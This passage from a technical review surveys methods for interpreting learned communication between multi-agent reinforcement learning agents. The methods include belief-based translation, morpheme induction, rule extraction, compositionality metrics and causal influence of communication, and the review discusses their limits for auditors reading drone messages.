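The belief-matching method of Andreas and colleagues picks an English phrase for each message, whereas a probe tests only one question at a time. The method requires records of both agents and people playing the same game. In their driving game, two cars that cannot see each other must reach their goals without colliding. The researchers recorded nearly 400 games between online workers, with more than 2,000 messages, and held out 100 games for testing.

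The agents' messages were lists of 64 numbers. The researchers trained one network to imitate how the agents chose messages in a given situation, and another to predict which common word or phrase a person would use in the same situation. Comparing beliefs over every possible situation would have taken too long, so they drew a sample of situations, added alternatives that the listener could not have ruled out, and averaged the mismatch in beliefs over the sample.

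The first test checked whether a listener could form a correct belief. The listener received a translated message and two candidate situations, and had to pick the one the sender had been in. The second test checked whether translation helped an agent drive. The table compares belief-based translation with a random dictionary and a conventional translator based on frequency of use.

| Translation | Correct guesses, human to agent | Correct guesses, agent to model of a human | Reward | Games completed |
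|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 50% | 1.35 | 64% |
| Conventional | 45% | 45% | 1.49 | 67% |
| Belief-based | 61% | 57% | 1.54 | 67% |

Without any translation, agents that shared a code guessed correctly 85% of the time, earned a reward of 1.93 and completed 71% of their games. Human pairs guessed correctly 77% of the time and completed 77% of their games.

The relevant figure for an operator who wants to read the agents' messages is 57%. This is only 7 points better than tossing a coin, while agents with a shared code do 35 points better. It is also an estimate, because the listener was a model fitted to the human records. The model considered the words in a phrase but not their order, and in the driving game it made the same choice as real people 77% of the time.

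The driving test provides only limited evidence about reading messages. The researchers replayed one side of a recorded human game, including its messages, which they translated for the agent. This tests translation only from English into the agents' code, and the replayed human could not react to anything the agent did. Agents with a random dictionary still completed 64% of their games, so most of the success did not depend on understanding the messages. Belief-based translation closed about a third of the gap in reward between a random dictionary and a shared code, but its completion rate was no better than the conventional translator's.

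The method worked better in referential games. The model of a human listener did slightly better with English translations of the agents' color descriptions than with people's own color words, apparently because the agents had found a more useful way to divide the colors. For photographs of birds, the translations suggested that the agents relied on coarse features such as size and color. In the driving game, a message may combine a position, a speed and an intention, and a single phrase taken from human players may not cover all three.

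### Finding meaningful parts

If agents send strings of symbols, parts of a string may have meanings of their own. Linguists call the smallest meaningful parts of a language morphemes; the morphemes of "unlocked" are "un", "lock" and "ed". *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2025) presents an algorithm that looks for such parts in agents' learned codes. Its input is a list of messages, each paired with a set of labels for what the message was about, such as {blocked, left}.

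The algorithm begins by listing candidates, which are all unbroken runs of symbols and all subsets of the labels. For each run f and subset m, it computes the mutual information between two yes-or-no variables, whether f appears in a record and whether m does:

I(F; M) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

where x is "f present" or "f absent", y is "m present" or "m absent", and the sum covers the four combinations. The algorithm enters the highest-scoring pair in its dictionary and deletes f and m from the records where they occur together. It then recounts and repeats until it runs out of symbols or labels. A pair's score may fall from one round to the next but may not rise, which prevents accidental associations among the leftovers from entering the dictionary with high scores.

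Boldt and Mortensen illustrate this with three records. The message "s" describes a square, "st" a square with a cross in it, and "ct" a circle with a cross in it. Because t appears in exactly the two records that include a cross, knowing whether t is present removes all 0.92 bits of uncertainty about the cross. Several pairs tie in such a small example, and the algorithm has rules for breaking ties. If it selects t and "cross" first, the remaining records match "s" with a square twice and "c" with a circle once, so the other two entries follow easily.

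To measure accuracy, the researchers generated artificial languages whose true dictionaries they knew. These included synonyms, ambiguous words and meaningless symbols, and some had as few as 50 records. The researchers scored each result by F1, which combines the share of the algorithm's entries that are correct with the share of true entries that it finds. The algorithm scored 0.788 when only exact matches counted and 0.899 with partial credit, compared with 0.379 and 0.726 for the best older method of aligning words in translated texts. Most of the algorithm's errors were small, such as one symbol too many in an otherwise correct entry. It did worst with few records, overlapping strings and languages in which the meaning of a message was not a combination of the meanings of its parts.

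The results on learned codes are harder to judge, because nobody has a true dictionary for them. In one game, the sender described objects with four attributes, each with four possible values. A code with one part per value would need 16 parts, but the algorithm listed 223, typically about three symbols long. Some dictionaries look sensible in places. In a game about concepts, the algorithm translated the string 3 6 as "not gray" and 6 12 6 12 as "green or yellow". But in a game about individual pictures, it listed the single symbol 29 separately under ellipse, rectangle, triangle, gray, green, white and yellow. The agents may have used 29 in all these ways, or they may have used it for some feature of the pictures that was not labeled.

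### Looking for exact rules

Boldt and Mortensen's algorithm accepts loose statistical associations. Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, look for rules without exceptions. Their method also starts from messages and labeled inputs, and has four steps:

1. Group the messages by the value of one attribute.
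2. In each group, find the positions that hold the same symbol in every message.
3. If several positions vary together, treat them as a combination.
4. Discard any position that holds the same symbol in all groups.

Suppose A sends 5-2-7 or 5-2-9 when the corridor is blocked, and 5-4-7 or 5-4-9 when it is clear. The first two positions are constant within each group, but the first is 5 in both, so the method discards it. The method then maps a 2 in second place to "blocked" and a 4 to "clear". The third position varies in the same way in both groups, so it must be about something else.

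Vanderplaetse and colleagues tried this on referential games with ten senders and ten listeners. Each picture in one set showed two shapes in one of four spatial relations. With one way of processing the images, seven of the ten positions in a message never changed, and six rules described the other three. For example, a 12 in the first of these three positions marked certain pairs of hollow shapes, while a 10 in all three marked two filled shapes of different kinds. The method found no rule for the spatial relation, which fits with the listeners picking the right picture only 23.5% of the time, a poor result.

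The second set consisted of photographs of people, animals and round objects, and listeners were right about 95% of the time. The method found between 12 and 25 rules for each sender, but these explained much less than the rules for the first set, where the agents had communicated less accurately. For one sender, every rule specified all eight of the positions that varied and gave one value of one attribute, such as "skateboarding", so the rules did not help to interpret messages they didn't list.

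The method reports only exact rules, so failing to find one is weak evidence that the messages lack the information. If a symbol coincided with "left of" in 90% of messages, the method would report nothing, although a probe would detect the association. The method would also miss a symbol that means "left" after one shape and "right" after another, because neither meaning is constant when the messages are grouped by spatial relation alone. Running a probe for the spatial relation on the same messages would be an easy way to check whether the information is there.

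### Translation without paired examples

All these methods require information about what each message described. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues trained a translator without it. Their agents played referential games with photographs from a public collection of about 117,000 images. The sender described a picture with six symbols from a vocabulary of 64, and the receiver had to find that picture among ten. The researchers trained the translator on two separate bodies of text, the recorded messages and the collection's English captions, without indicating which message belonged with which caption.

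One method starts with a language model trained on English and trains it further on the agents' messages, so that it represents both languages in the same internal space. Denoising and back-translation then improve the translations. In denoising, the model learns to restore deliberately garbled sentences. In back-translation, it translates a message into English as well as it currently can, then learns to recover the original message from that English. It also translates captions into the agents' language and learns to recover the original captions.

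The researchers compared each translation with the five captions people had written for the picture and kept the best match. They measured overlap with BLEU, which scores shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100. Scores ranged from 6.1, when all the wrong pictures in the game came from the same broad group as the target, such as animals, to 9.2, when each wrong picture came from a different category. Messages from untrained agents scored 0.07. Chinese captions translated by the same method scored 5.65, but the researchers had Chinese captions for only about 30,000 images, so the lower score does not show that the agents' code is easier to translate than Chinese.

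Another measure, the CLIP score, uses a network trained on images and text to rate how well a sentence fits an image. The best translations scored 0.19, compared with 0.15 for the untrained agents and 0.29 for real captions, so they closed a bit under a third of the gap between the two. They often captured the main object but missed the details.

The translations also included invented details. One described its picture correctly but then added "and a mouse", although the picture contained no mouse. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to produce captions of a certain length and added words to reach it. For a crash investigator, this would be worse than a gap, because the invented words are as fluent as the decoded ones and the sentence alone gives no way to tell them apart.

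The English text in this experiment was also about as suitable as it could be, since it described the same collection of pictures that the agents saw. The closest equivalent for a swarm would be a large set of written reports about similar flights. Even when the game was the same, how well the translator did on each picture was almost uncorrelated between training runs.

### Extracting a whole protocol

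A dictionary covers what senders mean, but an engineer may also want to know what receivers do in response. *Towards Semantic Communication Protocols* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2022) extracts both from a learned protocol for radio access. Two devices with data packets waiting share one channel through a base station. In each cycle, each device sends the station a short control message about its queue, and the station sends one back. The device then transmits a packet, discards one or stays silent. If both devices transmit at once, the packets collide and are lost. The control messages are lists of eight numbers, shaped by reinforcement learning.

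The researchers fed the trained networks queue states from training and recorded the resulting messages and actions. This gave them chains of the form state, message to the station, message from the station, action. They then merged messages that activated the network in similar patterns or led to the same results, and replaced each cluster with a symbol. Merging can make a symbol ambiguous, since two messages that led to different actions may end up in the same cluster, so they labeled each link with how often the original network had used it. They wrote the resulting rules in ProbLog, a programming language for logic with probabilities. For example, a rule might be that a certain message from the station leads to transmission with probability 0.9.

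The method reduced 10 different messages to the station to 4, and 50 messages from the station to 3. The rules took up about a kilobyte, compared with 4.55 megabytes for the networks. Throughput stayed the same, at 0.729 packets per cycle. An engineer can also edit the rules, and Seo and colleagues showed how to find rules that cause collisions and change them without retraining. In their comparison, the networks had 0.275 collisions per cycle and the rule-based protocol had none.

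That improvement is useful for running a network, but it means the rules do not faithfully copy the original devices' behavior. Explaining why those devices collided would require rules that reproduce the collisions. For interpretation, it would be more informative to report how often the rules and the original devices choose the same action in the same state, including states where the devices make mistakes.

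The extraction is feasible because there are so few states. In one illustrated case, each queue has three possible states, so there are only nine joint states. *Enabling the Wireless Metaverse via Semantic Multiverse Communication* (2022) describes feeding in every possible combination of states, which is safer than relying on states seen in training but quickly becomes impossible as the states grow more complex. Park, Ko and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Semantic Communication Protocols for 6G*, note that the rules can contain only what the network has learned, so a change in the environment still requires retraining. Seo and colleagues also found that networks trained on the same traffic statistics had no messages or links in common.

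Some researchers working on wireless protocols have since turned to language models. *LLM-Empowered Agentic MAC Protocols* (2025) describes agents that reason in words about the state of the network but still exchange numerical symbols. It treats translating such symbols into readable logic as a separate, optional task to do afterwards.

### Limits of recorded data

In nearly all of this work, the analyst decides in advance what the messages could mean. Wolff and colleagues tested one hypothesis per game, and Boldt and Mortensen's algorithm can use only the labels it receives. This is a problem when two facts occur together. Suppose that whenever debris blocks the corridor in the test building, it also covers the lamp. A probe for "blocked" may then score 95% even if A is reporting darkness. The analyst cannot tell the two meanings apart from the log, however long it is, and will discover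 the mistake only when somebody turns off the light in a clear corridor. The best precaution is to record some flights in which one plausible meaning is true and the other is not.

Situations that are rare in operation are also rare in the log. If a hazard arises on one flight in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that a log of 1,000 flights doesn't contain it, and it takes about 3,000 flights to reduce that chance to 5%. Even then, the analyst may have only one or two examples. Some methods make this worse by cleaning the data. Vanderplaetse and colleagues dropped any message that made up less than 15% of a sender's messages for a given combination of shapes. This is reasonable when looking for the usual code, but it would delete a warning that A sends on one in ten flights past the same obstacle. If a simulator is available, the analyst can present the rare situation to the sender directly, as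 Kajić and colleagues did.

Finally, B may ignore a fact that an analyst can decode, such as A's battery level. If B's network begins by multiplying the message m by a matrix W₂, any part of m that W₂ maps to zero has no effect on B, but a probe can still read it perfectly. If B returns to base whenever A's battery is low in a log, the reason may be that B's own battery is low at the same time. To find out whether B uses A's battery level, the analyst has to change that part of the message and watch what B does in an otherwise identical situation.

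## How much the messages say, and in what form

Besides decoding particular messages, researchers score whole codes on how much information the messages carry and whether their parts have meanings of their own. In a compositional code, the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts, as in "red square". If A describes obstacles by two attributes with 100 possible values each, an analyst needs a dictionary of 200 entries for a compositional code but 10,000 for an arbitrary one, because each combination needs its own entry.

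### Topographic similarity

The usual measure of compositionality is topographic similarity, which Vanderplaetse and colleagues still describe as widely used in 2026. It tests whether similar inputs get similar messages. For every pair of inputs, the analyst counts the attributes that differ and finds the edit distance between the two messages, which is the number of symbols that must change to turn one into the other. Topographic similarity is the Spearman correlation between these two sets of numbers, which is the ordinary correlation between their ranks.

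Suppose a sender describes four objects with two symbols each:

| Object | Compositional code | Arbitrary code |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | ac | ac |
| Red square | ad | bd |
| Blue circle | bc | ad |
| Blue square | bd | bc |

Four of the six pairs of objects differ in one attribute, and two differ in both. Under the compositional code, the messages differ by one symbol in the first four pairs and by two in the others. The two lists of distances match exactly, so the topographic similarity is 1.

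Under the arbitrary code, the pairs that differ in both attributes have messages only one symbol apart, while objects of the same color have messages with no symbol in common. Tied distances share an average rank, so a distance of 1 has rank 2.5 and a distance of 2 has rank 5.5, which are 1 below and 2 above the overall average. Multiplying each pair's object and message deviations and adding the products gives −6, compared with 12 for a perfect match, so the topographic similarity is −0.5. A receiver can use either code equally well. Tests this small can also mislead, because one in three random assignments of these four messages would score a perfect 1.

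Trained agents usually score low. In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018) measured scores of 0.13 to 0.26 for agents that described things such as cats and sofas from lists of attributes. Boldt and Mortensen (2025) found scores from 0.04 to 0.39 in five learned codes. Oddly, the parts of the lowest-scoring code came closest to having a single meaning each, averaging 1.01 labels per part. That code also had the most synonyms, which may explain its low score, since synonyms make messages about similar things look different.

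The measure can also miss other kinds of structure. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (2025) points out that not every compositional code strings its parts together. In English, "sang" combines "sing" with the past tense, but no separate piece of the word means "past".

### Context independence

A second measure, context independence, tests whether each symbol keeps its meaning from one message to the next. Bogin, Geva and Berant (2018), in *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers*, estimate two probabilities with a model that aligns symbols with concepts: p(v | c), the probability of symbol v given concept c, and p(c | v), the reverse. For each concept, they take the symbol v_c that points to it most strongly. The score is then

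CI = (1/|C|) Σ p(v_c | c) · p(c | v_c),

where |C| is the number of concepts and the sum runs over all of them. A code with one symbol for each concept and one concept for each symbol scores 1.

In the arbitrary code above, the symbol a always goes with circles and b with squares, so "circle" and "square" each score 1. But c means "red" in a message about a circle and "blue" in a message about a square. For red and for blue, both probabilities are therefore 0.5, and their product is 0.25. The average over the four concepts is 0.625, a fairly high score for a code with a topographic similarity of −0.5.

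In the experiments of Bogin and colleagues, a speaker told a listener which colored blocks to collect on a grid, and how many. One of the resulting codes scored 0.74 on a measure of how well messages line up with concepts. It used 7 for yellow and 6 for one, so "7 6" meant one yellow block, but three gray blocks were "1". Random messages scored at most 0.03. A scripted speaker that gave each task its own fixed, random string scored only 0.09 to 0.17, although its messages were unambiguous, so a low score doesn't mean that messages lack information. As Lowe and colleagues note, the measure also doesn't test whether the listener uses the messages, so a high score doesn't mean that it does.

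### Codes that number the cases

*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) shows why agents often end up with low scores. The experiment used 64 objects, each with one of four colors, four shapes and four styles. A questioning agent was told which two attributes to report, such as color and shape, but only an answering agent could see the object. In each of two rounds, each agent sent the other one symbol. The agents trained on 80% of the objects.

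When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used its two symbols to number the objects. Both "14, 31" and "40, 1" meant the filled red triangle. The agents made no errors on the training objects, but they named both attributes of new objects correctly only 25.6% of the time, because those objects had no agreed numbers.

The researchers then gave the questioner three symbols and the answerer twelve, one for each attribute and each value, but the agents still didn't use them that way. The questioner announced the whole task in the first round, and the answerer used pairs of symbols whose meaning depended on the task. Success on new objects rose to 38.5%. The agents developed a readable code only after the researchers cut the answerer to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. One question then always meant "color?", and the answer 1 to it always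 meant "blue". Success on new objects rose to 74.4%.

### Agents that succeed with images of noise

Even when agents communicate about photographs, their symbols need not stand for anything a person would see in them. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) rebuilt the two-picture referential game from Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016). Both agents saw the same two pictures in one version, and different pictures of the same two kinds of object in the other, which should encourage symbols for "dog" or "chair". After training, the researchers replaced the pictures with random noise. The agents still succeeded in 95% of games after training on the first version and 87% after training on the second, compared with 50% for guessing.

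In a further test, the researchers showed the sender 1,000 pairs of noise images and swapped which image in each pair was the target. The sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of the pairs. A symbol seems to express a comparison between the two images, perhaps something like "the one with more contrast at the top", rather than a property of one image.

The agents' internal representations had also become less faithful to the pictures. The researchers listed how similar every pair of images was in each agent's network, then correlated the lists. The sender's and receiver's lists correlated at 0.98 with each other, but at only 0.33 with a list based on the original image features. Two photographs of avocados had become dissimilar, while a cabin in a field and a telephone had become very similar.

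Success on noise does not prove that the symbols carried no information about objects when the agents saw real photographs. Both agents must have seen the same noise, or they would have had nothing to communicate. Agents trained on the second version scored 98% on real pictures when both saw the same ones, and 11 points lower on noise, so something about real pictures helped. But the experiment does show that success in the game is not evidence that the symbols name objects. An analyst who tabulates symbols against the target's category but doesn't record the other picture would be looking for the wrong kind of meaning.

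### Structure, new cases and new listeners

Kottur's results suggest that agents need a compositional code to handle new combinations. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020) tested this on a larger scale. A sender described inputs with two to four attributes, each with 4 to 100 possible values, and a receiver had to reconstruct them. Training excluded 10% of the combinations. Agents handled these almost perfectly once there were enough possible inputs, so Kottur's 64 objects may have been too few.

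The study measured compositionality with topographic similarity and two new measures. The main new one, positional disentanglement, is high when each position in a message is informative about only one attribute. When training runs were compared within each of 141 settings, compositionality was significantly correlated with success on new combinations in only 4, about as many as chance could produce. This test was weak, since most settings had at most ten runs, and with ten runs a correlation has to reach about 0.8 to be significant at the study's threshold. More convincing evidence comes from one setting with many successful runs, where codes that handled over 98% of new combinations had topographic similarities anywhere from 0.11 to 0.64.

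One of these partly structured codes described two attributes, each with 100 values, in messages with three positions. The receiver could identify the first attribute 89% of the time from the third position alone, and the second attribute 68% of the time from the second position alone. The first position was useless by itself, but it resolved the cases that the other two left ambiguous. An analyst who looked only at the second and third positions could read most of this code but would be wrong about the rest.

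The relation holds in one direction, from positional disentanglement to success on new combinations. Of the codes that scored above 0.5 on that measure, 90% succeeded on more than 80% of new combinations, compared with 11% of the codes that scored above 0.5 on topographic similarity.

Compositional codes were also easier to learn. Chaabouni and colleagues froze trained senders and taught their codes to new receivers. The correlation between compositionality and learning speed was as high as 0.87 for receivers built like the originals, and about 0.35 for a different type of network. A decoder is also a new receiver, so it may learn compositional codes faster too, though the benefit may depend on its design.

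The training setup can make structured codes emerge reliably. In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026), several agents each saw part of a video and sent their own symbols. A compositional code emerged in 54% of training runs with two agents and in all 80 runs with four, where positional disentanglement averaged 0.999. Control experiments indicated that the improvement came from having several senders that each compress a partial view, rather than from a larger channel.

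### Empty, redundant and compressed messages

Karten, Kailas and colleagues (2023) write in *On the Role of Emergent Communication for Social Learning* that in most cases learned messages are poorly compressed and have "little or null information". This description combines several conditions that an analyst should distinguish. An empty message does not depend on what the sender observes. A redundant message repeats something the receiver already knows or can get from another message. A compressed message is informative, but the sender uses the same symbol for several situations.

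The paper cites earlier work for its general claim and measures only redundancy and size itself. In a traffic game with ten cars that could not see each other, messages from a standard method took up 512 bits, and there were 587 times as many distinct messages as observations and intentions to express. The paper's method cut this to 64 bits with no surplus, and raised the success rate from 82% to 100%. Lists of decimal numbers almost never repeat exactly, so even a highly informative sender will produce a huge number of distinct ones, and the standard method's surplus does not mean that its messages were empty.

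Empty messages do occur, as in the stalemate in which A always sends 0, and simple learners sometimes get stuck in codes that are partly empty. I know of no survey showing that most learned messages are empty, and some recent evidence suggests otherwise. *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) disrupted the messages of trained agents and found that performance fell significantly. However, its method trains agents to send informative messages, so the result is only weak evidence about agents trained on reward alone.

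The evidence for redundancy is stronger. *MUTE* (Zuo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the value of each message as the difference in the team's expected reward with and without it. It then trains the agents to stop sending low-value messages while keeping their behavior close to the original. This removed 80% to 90% of communication in several games, and up to 99%, with performance comparable to leading methods.

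That doesn't show that the deleted messages carried no information. A message can be informative but irrelevant to the reward, and the agents may have learned to put more information into the remaining messages. If two drones report the same obstacle, each report has a value near zero because the other is enough, yet losing both could cause a crash. Zuo and colleagues argue that their training keeps one of the two. An auditor who tests messages one at a time could wrongly conclude that neither report matters.

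Redundancy also occurs within a code. All five codes that Boldt and Mortensen analyzed had more synonymy than ambiguity. In the most extreme case, the choice of form for a given meaning had an entropy of 2.99 bits, about the same as choosing among eight equally common synonyms. They attribute this to training, which penalizes ambiguity because it causes mistakes but does not penalize redundancy.

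The 2018 study of cats and sofas is a clear case of compression. When messages could have at most two symbols, the speaker used only 31 different messages for 363 concepts, or about 12 concepts per message. The listener still picked the right object out of five in 92% of games. A listener would be expected to do well even with so few messages. If they divided the concepts evenly and the listener guessed whenever two candidates shared a message, it would be right about 94% of the time. Allowing up to ten symbols raised the number of messages to 355 and the success rate to 98.5%.

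Zhang, Zhong and Yu (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol*, score five standard methods by the entropy of their messages relative to task success, and find that entropy falls during training. This result is easy to misread because they compute entropy from the sizes of the numbers within a message. A sender that puts all the weight on one of four numbers has low entropy by this measure, whether it always picks the same number and conveys no information, or picks a different one for each of four equally likely situations and conveys two bits.

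*Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) reports that agents kept performing well when their messages underwent heavy lossy compression, which suggests that much of the detail was unnecessary. It also plots the messages from one successful episode and treats the distinct message at each time step as evidence of meaning, although messages that only counted the steps would also differ at each one.

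### Success with opposite interpretations

So far, sender and receiver have agreed on how to use each symbol. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) shows that a team can succeed without this agreement. Two agents in separate rooms take turns as sender and receiver. The sender sees a red or green light, and the receiver opens or closes a switch. In one version, the receiver should open the switch for red and close it for green. The agents share only the signal and the reward, so the sender never sees what the receiver does, and neither knows the rule.

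After 10,000 rounds, the pairs earned the maximum reward. Yet in about half of the rounds, averaged over 1,000 repetitions, the receiver responded to the signal differently than the sender would have. Suppose agent 1 sends x for red and agent 2 responds by opening the switch, but agent 2 sends x for green and agent 1 responds by closing it. Every round succeeds, even though x means red when agent 1 sends it and green when agent 2 does.

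Adding a third agent exposes the mismatch. When the researchers added one to the trained pairs, the group earned an average of only 0.80 out of a possible 1 after another 10,000 rounds. Groups of three that had all interacted from the start reached 0.99, and misunderstandings fell to 2%. This is because agents 1 and 3 must both send signals that agent 2 reads correctly, so they must use the same signals. Agent 1 must also read agent 3's signals correctly, so it must read signals the same way it sends them. This argument doesn't hold if two of the three never interact, and the misunderstandings returned when the experiment tested that case.

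*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes similar cases in which agents used different codes depending on their role. Drones that run identical copies of one network should avoid this problem, unless the network also receives each drone's identity or role.

"Misunderstanding" is a slightly loaded word for this, since each direction of the channel has a perfectly consistent code. But an analyst who pooled both senders' messages in one log could be seriously misled. In that log, x would accompany red half the time and green half the time, so it would seem to carry no information. Separate tables for each sender would show that it conveys a full bit.

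### Useful codes that do not resemble language

One reply to these findings is that agents don't need a humanlike code. Lazaridou and Baroni note that agents develop a code sufficient for the task, and argue that expecting more is wishful thinking. This seems right as an account of what training rewards. Kottur's agents performed perfectly on their training objects using codes that only numbered the objects, and many of Chaabouni's agents handled new combinations using codes with little visible structure.

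The reply is weaker if it means that these codes are efficient. In Chaabouni's larger settings, the agents needed on average about six times as many possible messages as there were inputs before any run succeeded. Lazaridou and Baroni also describe agents that gave the most frequent inputs the longest messages, the reverse of human language, because they were not penalized for length and longer messages were easier to tell apart.

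Arbitrary codes may also become harder to use as tasks grow more complex. Listeners paired with Bogin and colleagues' scripted speaker completed nearly every task when the only job was collecting blocks. With three kinds of job, they completed 22%, compared with 93% for agents that had developed their own, more regular code. The researchers acknowledge that a larger network with more training could probably memorize the arbitrary code.

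An auditor may still be able to decode a working code that doesn't resemble language, but success on the task doesn't guarantee that the code is readable. If the code merely numbers the situations, a dictionary built from a thousand known ones won't help the auditor interpret the message for a new one. An efficient code will probably leave out whatever the receiver can already see. *Context-dependent communication under environmental constraints* (2023) notes that such a code looks "imperfect" to an observer who considers only the signal. Suppose B can see two doors and A's bit means "the left one". The auditor can't tell which door B should take unless the log also records where B was and which way it was facing.

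## Changing messages to see what receivers do

A log of flights can show that drone B's behavior matches drone A's messages, but not that B uses them. If B has a sonar that detects a blocked corridor as reliably as A's camera, B will turn back whenever A sends 1 for "blocked", even if the messages have no effect on B's network.

To find out whether the message affects what B does, an investigator has to intervene by changing only the message. If B's sonar reports an obstacle and B still turns back when the message is changed to 0, the message made no difference in that situation. B may still depend on the message when the sonar fails, so the investigator has to repeat the test in other situations.

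### Messages that match actions but change nothing

Lowe and colleagues showed how badly correlation can mislead, using matrix communication games. In each round, two agents see two tables of payoffs, one for each agent. One agent sends a symbol, and the other sees it and replies with a symbol of its own. Both then choose actions simultaneously, and each earns the entry in its own table for that pair of actions. Each agent had 2, 4 or 8 possible actions, and the channel had 4, 6 or 10 symbols. The agents' interests only partly overlapped.

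When the payoff tables stayed the same in every round, the agents did not learn to communicate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, each agent settled on a single action, so it had nothing to announce. The researchers then drew new payoffs every round from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 3. This made each agent harder to predict, so messages could be useful.

To see whether communication had developed, they measured speaker consistency, which tests whether an agent's message predicts its own next action. A normalized version had appeared in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018). The formula is

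SC = Σ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))],

where p(a, m) is how often the agent sends message m and then takes action a, and the sum covers all actions and messages. This is the mutual information between message and action, here in nats. With two actions it can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69.

In test games with two actions, the agents scored 0.187, compared with 0.001 for random messages. Context independence was also higher, at 0.408 compared with 0.137. A chart of one trained pair seemed to show an agent announcing its next action.

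The researchers then trained new agents with a scrambled channel. Each agent chose its messages as before, but the other agent received a random symbol instead, so the chosen messages could not affect anything. In another variant, they left the part of the network that produces messages untrained, and in a third, they gave each agent separate networks for actions and messages.

| Training setup | SC, 2 actions | SC, 4 actions | SC, 8 actions | Reward, 2 actions |
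|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 | 1.43 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 | 1.42 |
| Untrained message output | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 | 1.39 |
| Separate networks | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 | 1.41 |

Scrambling the messages barely changed the reward. It also barely changed speaker consistency, even though no agent received the messages used to calculate it. The agents were therefore signaling their intentions without communicating them to each other.

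### How a shared network produces the pattern

The last two rows of the table point to the cause. In the normal setup, an agent's observation passes through two shared layers, and separate output layers turn the result into an action and a message. For the agent to choose the right action, the shared layers must represent situations so that a linear rule can separate those that call for action 1 from those that call for action 2. The message output also applies a linear rule to this representation, so it tends to divide situations along similar lines, even if its weights are random.

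In a simplified case, suppose the last shared layer produces a vector v before the agent takes action 1 and −v before it takes action 2. The message output multiplies this vector by a matrix W to score each symbol, then sends the one with the highest score. The scores are Wv before action 1 and −Wv before action 2, so the symbol that scores highest before action 1 scores lowest before action 2. Barring ties, the agent will send different symbols before the two actions, whatever W contains. Lowe and colleagues plotted the activity of the last layer for 100 games and found that situations separated by action in the shared network, but not in a separate message network.

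This explains why the messages contained information but not why the other agent ignored it. To find out, the researchers trained probes to predict one agent's action with and without that agent's message. Removing the message hardly reduced accuracy. Both agents could see both payoff tables, which apparently provided nearly as much information about the agent's choice as its message did.

The pattern also appeared when the agents remembered the previous five rounds and trained with a different algorithm. With two actions, speaker consistency was 0.169 normally, 0.195 with scrambling and 0.016 with separate networks. Lowe and colleagues point out that sharing layers between outputs is common practice, so the same false evidence could appear in a robot team, though they don't claim that such empty signaling is common elsewhere.

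### Influence within a single situation

To measure listening directly, Lowe and colleagues proposed the causal influence of communication, or CIC. It requires access to both agents' networks. The one-step version works as follows:

1. Generate a situation, with an observation for each agent.
2. For every message m in the vocabulary, compute the probability p(m) that the sender would choose it in this situation.
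3. Give each message to the receiver in turn, and note the probability p(a | m) of each of its actions.
4. Multiply to get p(a, m) = p(a | m) p(m), and add over the messages to get p(a).
5. Add up p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))] over all actions and messages.
6. Repeat for many situations and average the results.

Step 5 uses the same formula as speaker consistency, but with the receiver's action. The probabilities come from changing the message in one fixed situation instead of counting what happened across many situations.

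Suppose A is equally likely to send 0 or 1, and B stops with probability 0.9 after a 1 and 0.1 after a 0. Overall, B stops half the time. "1 and stop" and "0 and go" each have probability 0.45. If B's action were independent of the message, each would have probability 0.25, so each contributes 0.45 log₂(0.45/0.25), or 0.382 bits. The other two combinations each contribute 0.05 log₂(0.05/0.25), or −0.116 bits. The total is 0.53 bits.

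Measuring one situation at a time matters when the effect of a message depends on the context. Suppose A's bit tells B which of two doors is blocked, with 1 for the left door and 0 for the right. B should stop after a 1 if it is heading for the left door, and after a 0 if it is heading for the right one. If B heads for each door on half of its flights, an analyst who pools the flights will see B stop after half of the 1s and half of the 0s, which gives an influence of zero. Measuring the influence separately for each door still gives 0.53 bits.

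Lowe and colleagues raised this objection to instantaneous coordination, another measure from Jaques and colleagues. The measure is the mutual information between one agent's message and the other's next action, pooled over all rounds. Suppose one agent always announces its action truthfully and the other always makes the best response. The second agent is clearly listening, but with random payoffs, the best response to a given announcement is equally likely to be either action, so the pooled score is zero on average.

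CIC can also miss a receiver's response to messages because of step 2. If A always sends 1 when the corridor is blocked, the message 0 has probability zero there. The formula then gives zero, even if a 0 would have changed B's action. The measure works only if the sender is somewhat unpredictable, as Lowe's senders were. To test the receiver of a reliable sender, an investigator should instead give all messages equal weight.

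### How little the messages changed

Lowe and colleagues computed CIC over 1,000 test games of each size. It was within 2% of its minimum in 89.3% of games with two actions, 97.9% with four and 99.9% with eight. They concluded that in the vast majority of games, an agent's message had no effect on its opponent's action.

The published values are easy to misread. Mutual information should be zero when messages have no effect, but the minimum here is 1.386 with two actions, 1.792 with four and 2.303 with eight. These minimums equal ln 4, ln 6 and ln 10, and the channels had 4, 6 and 10 symbols, so the calculation seems to have added the natural log of the number of symbols. The paper doesn't explain this constant, but averaging over the messages in step 4 instead of summing would produce exactly these minimums. Subtracting the constant leaves an average influence of 0.022 nats with two actions,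 0.005 with four and roughly zero with eight.

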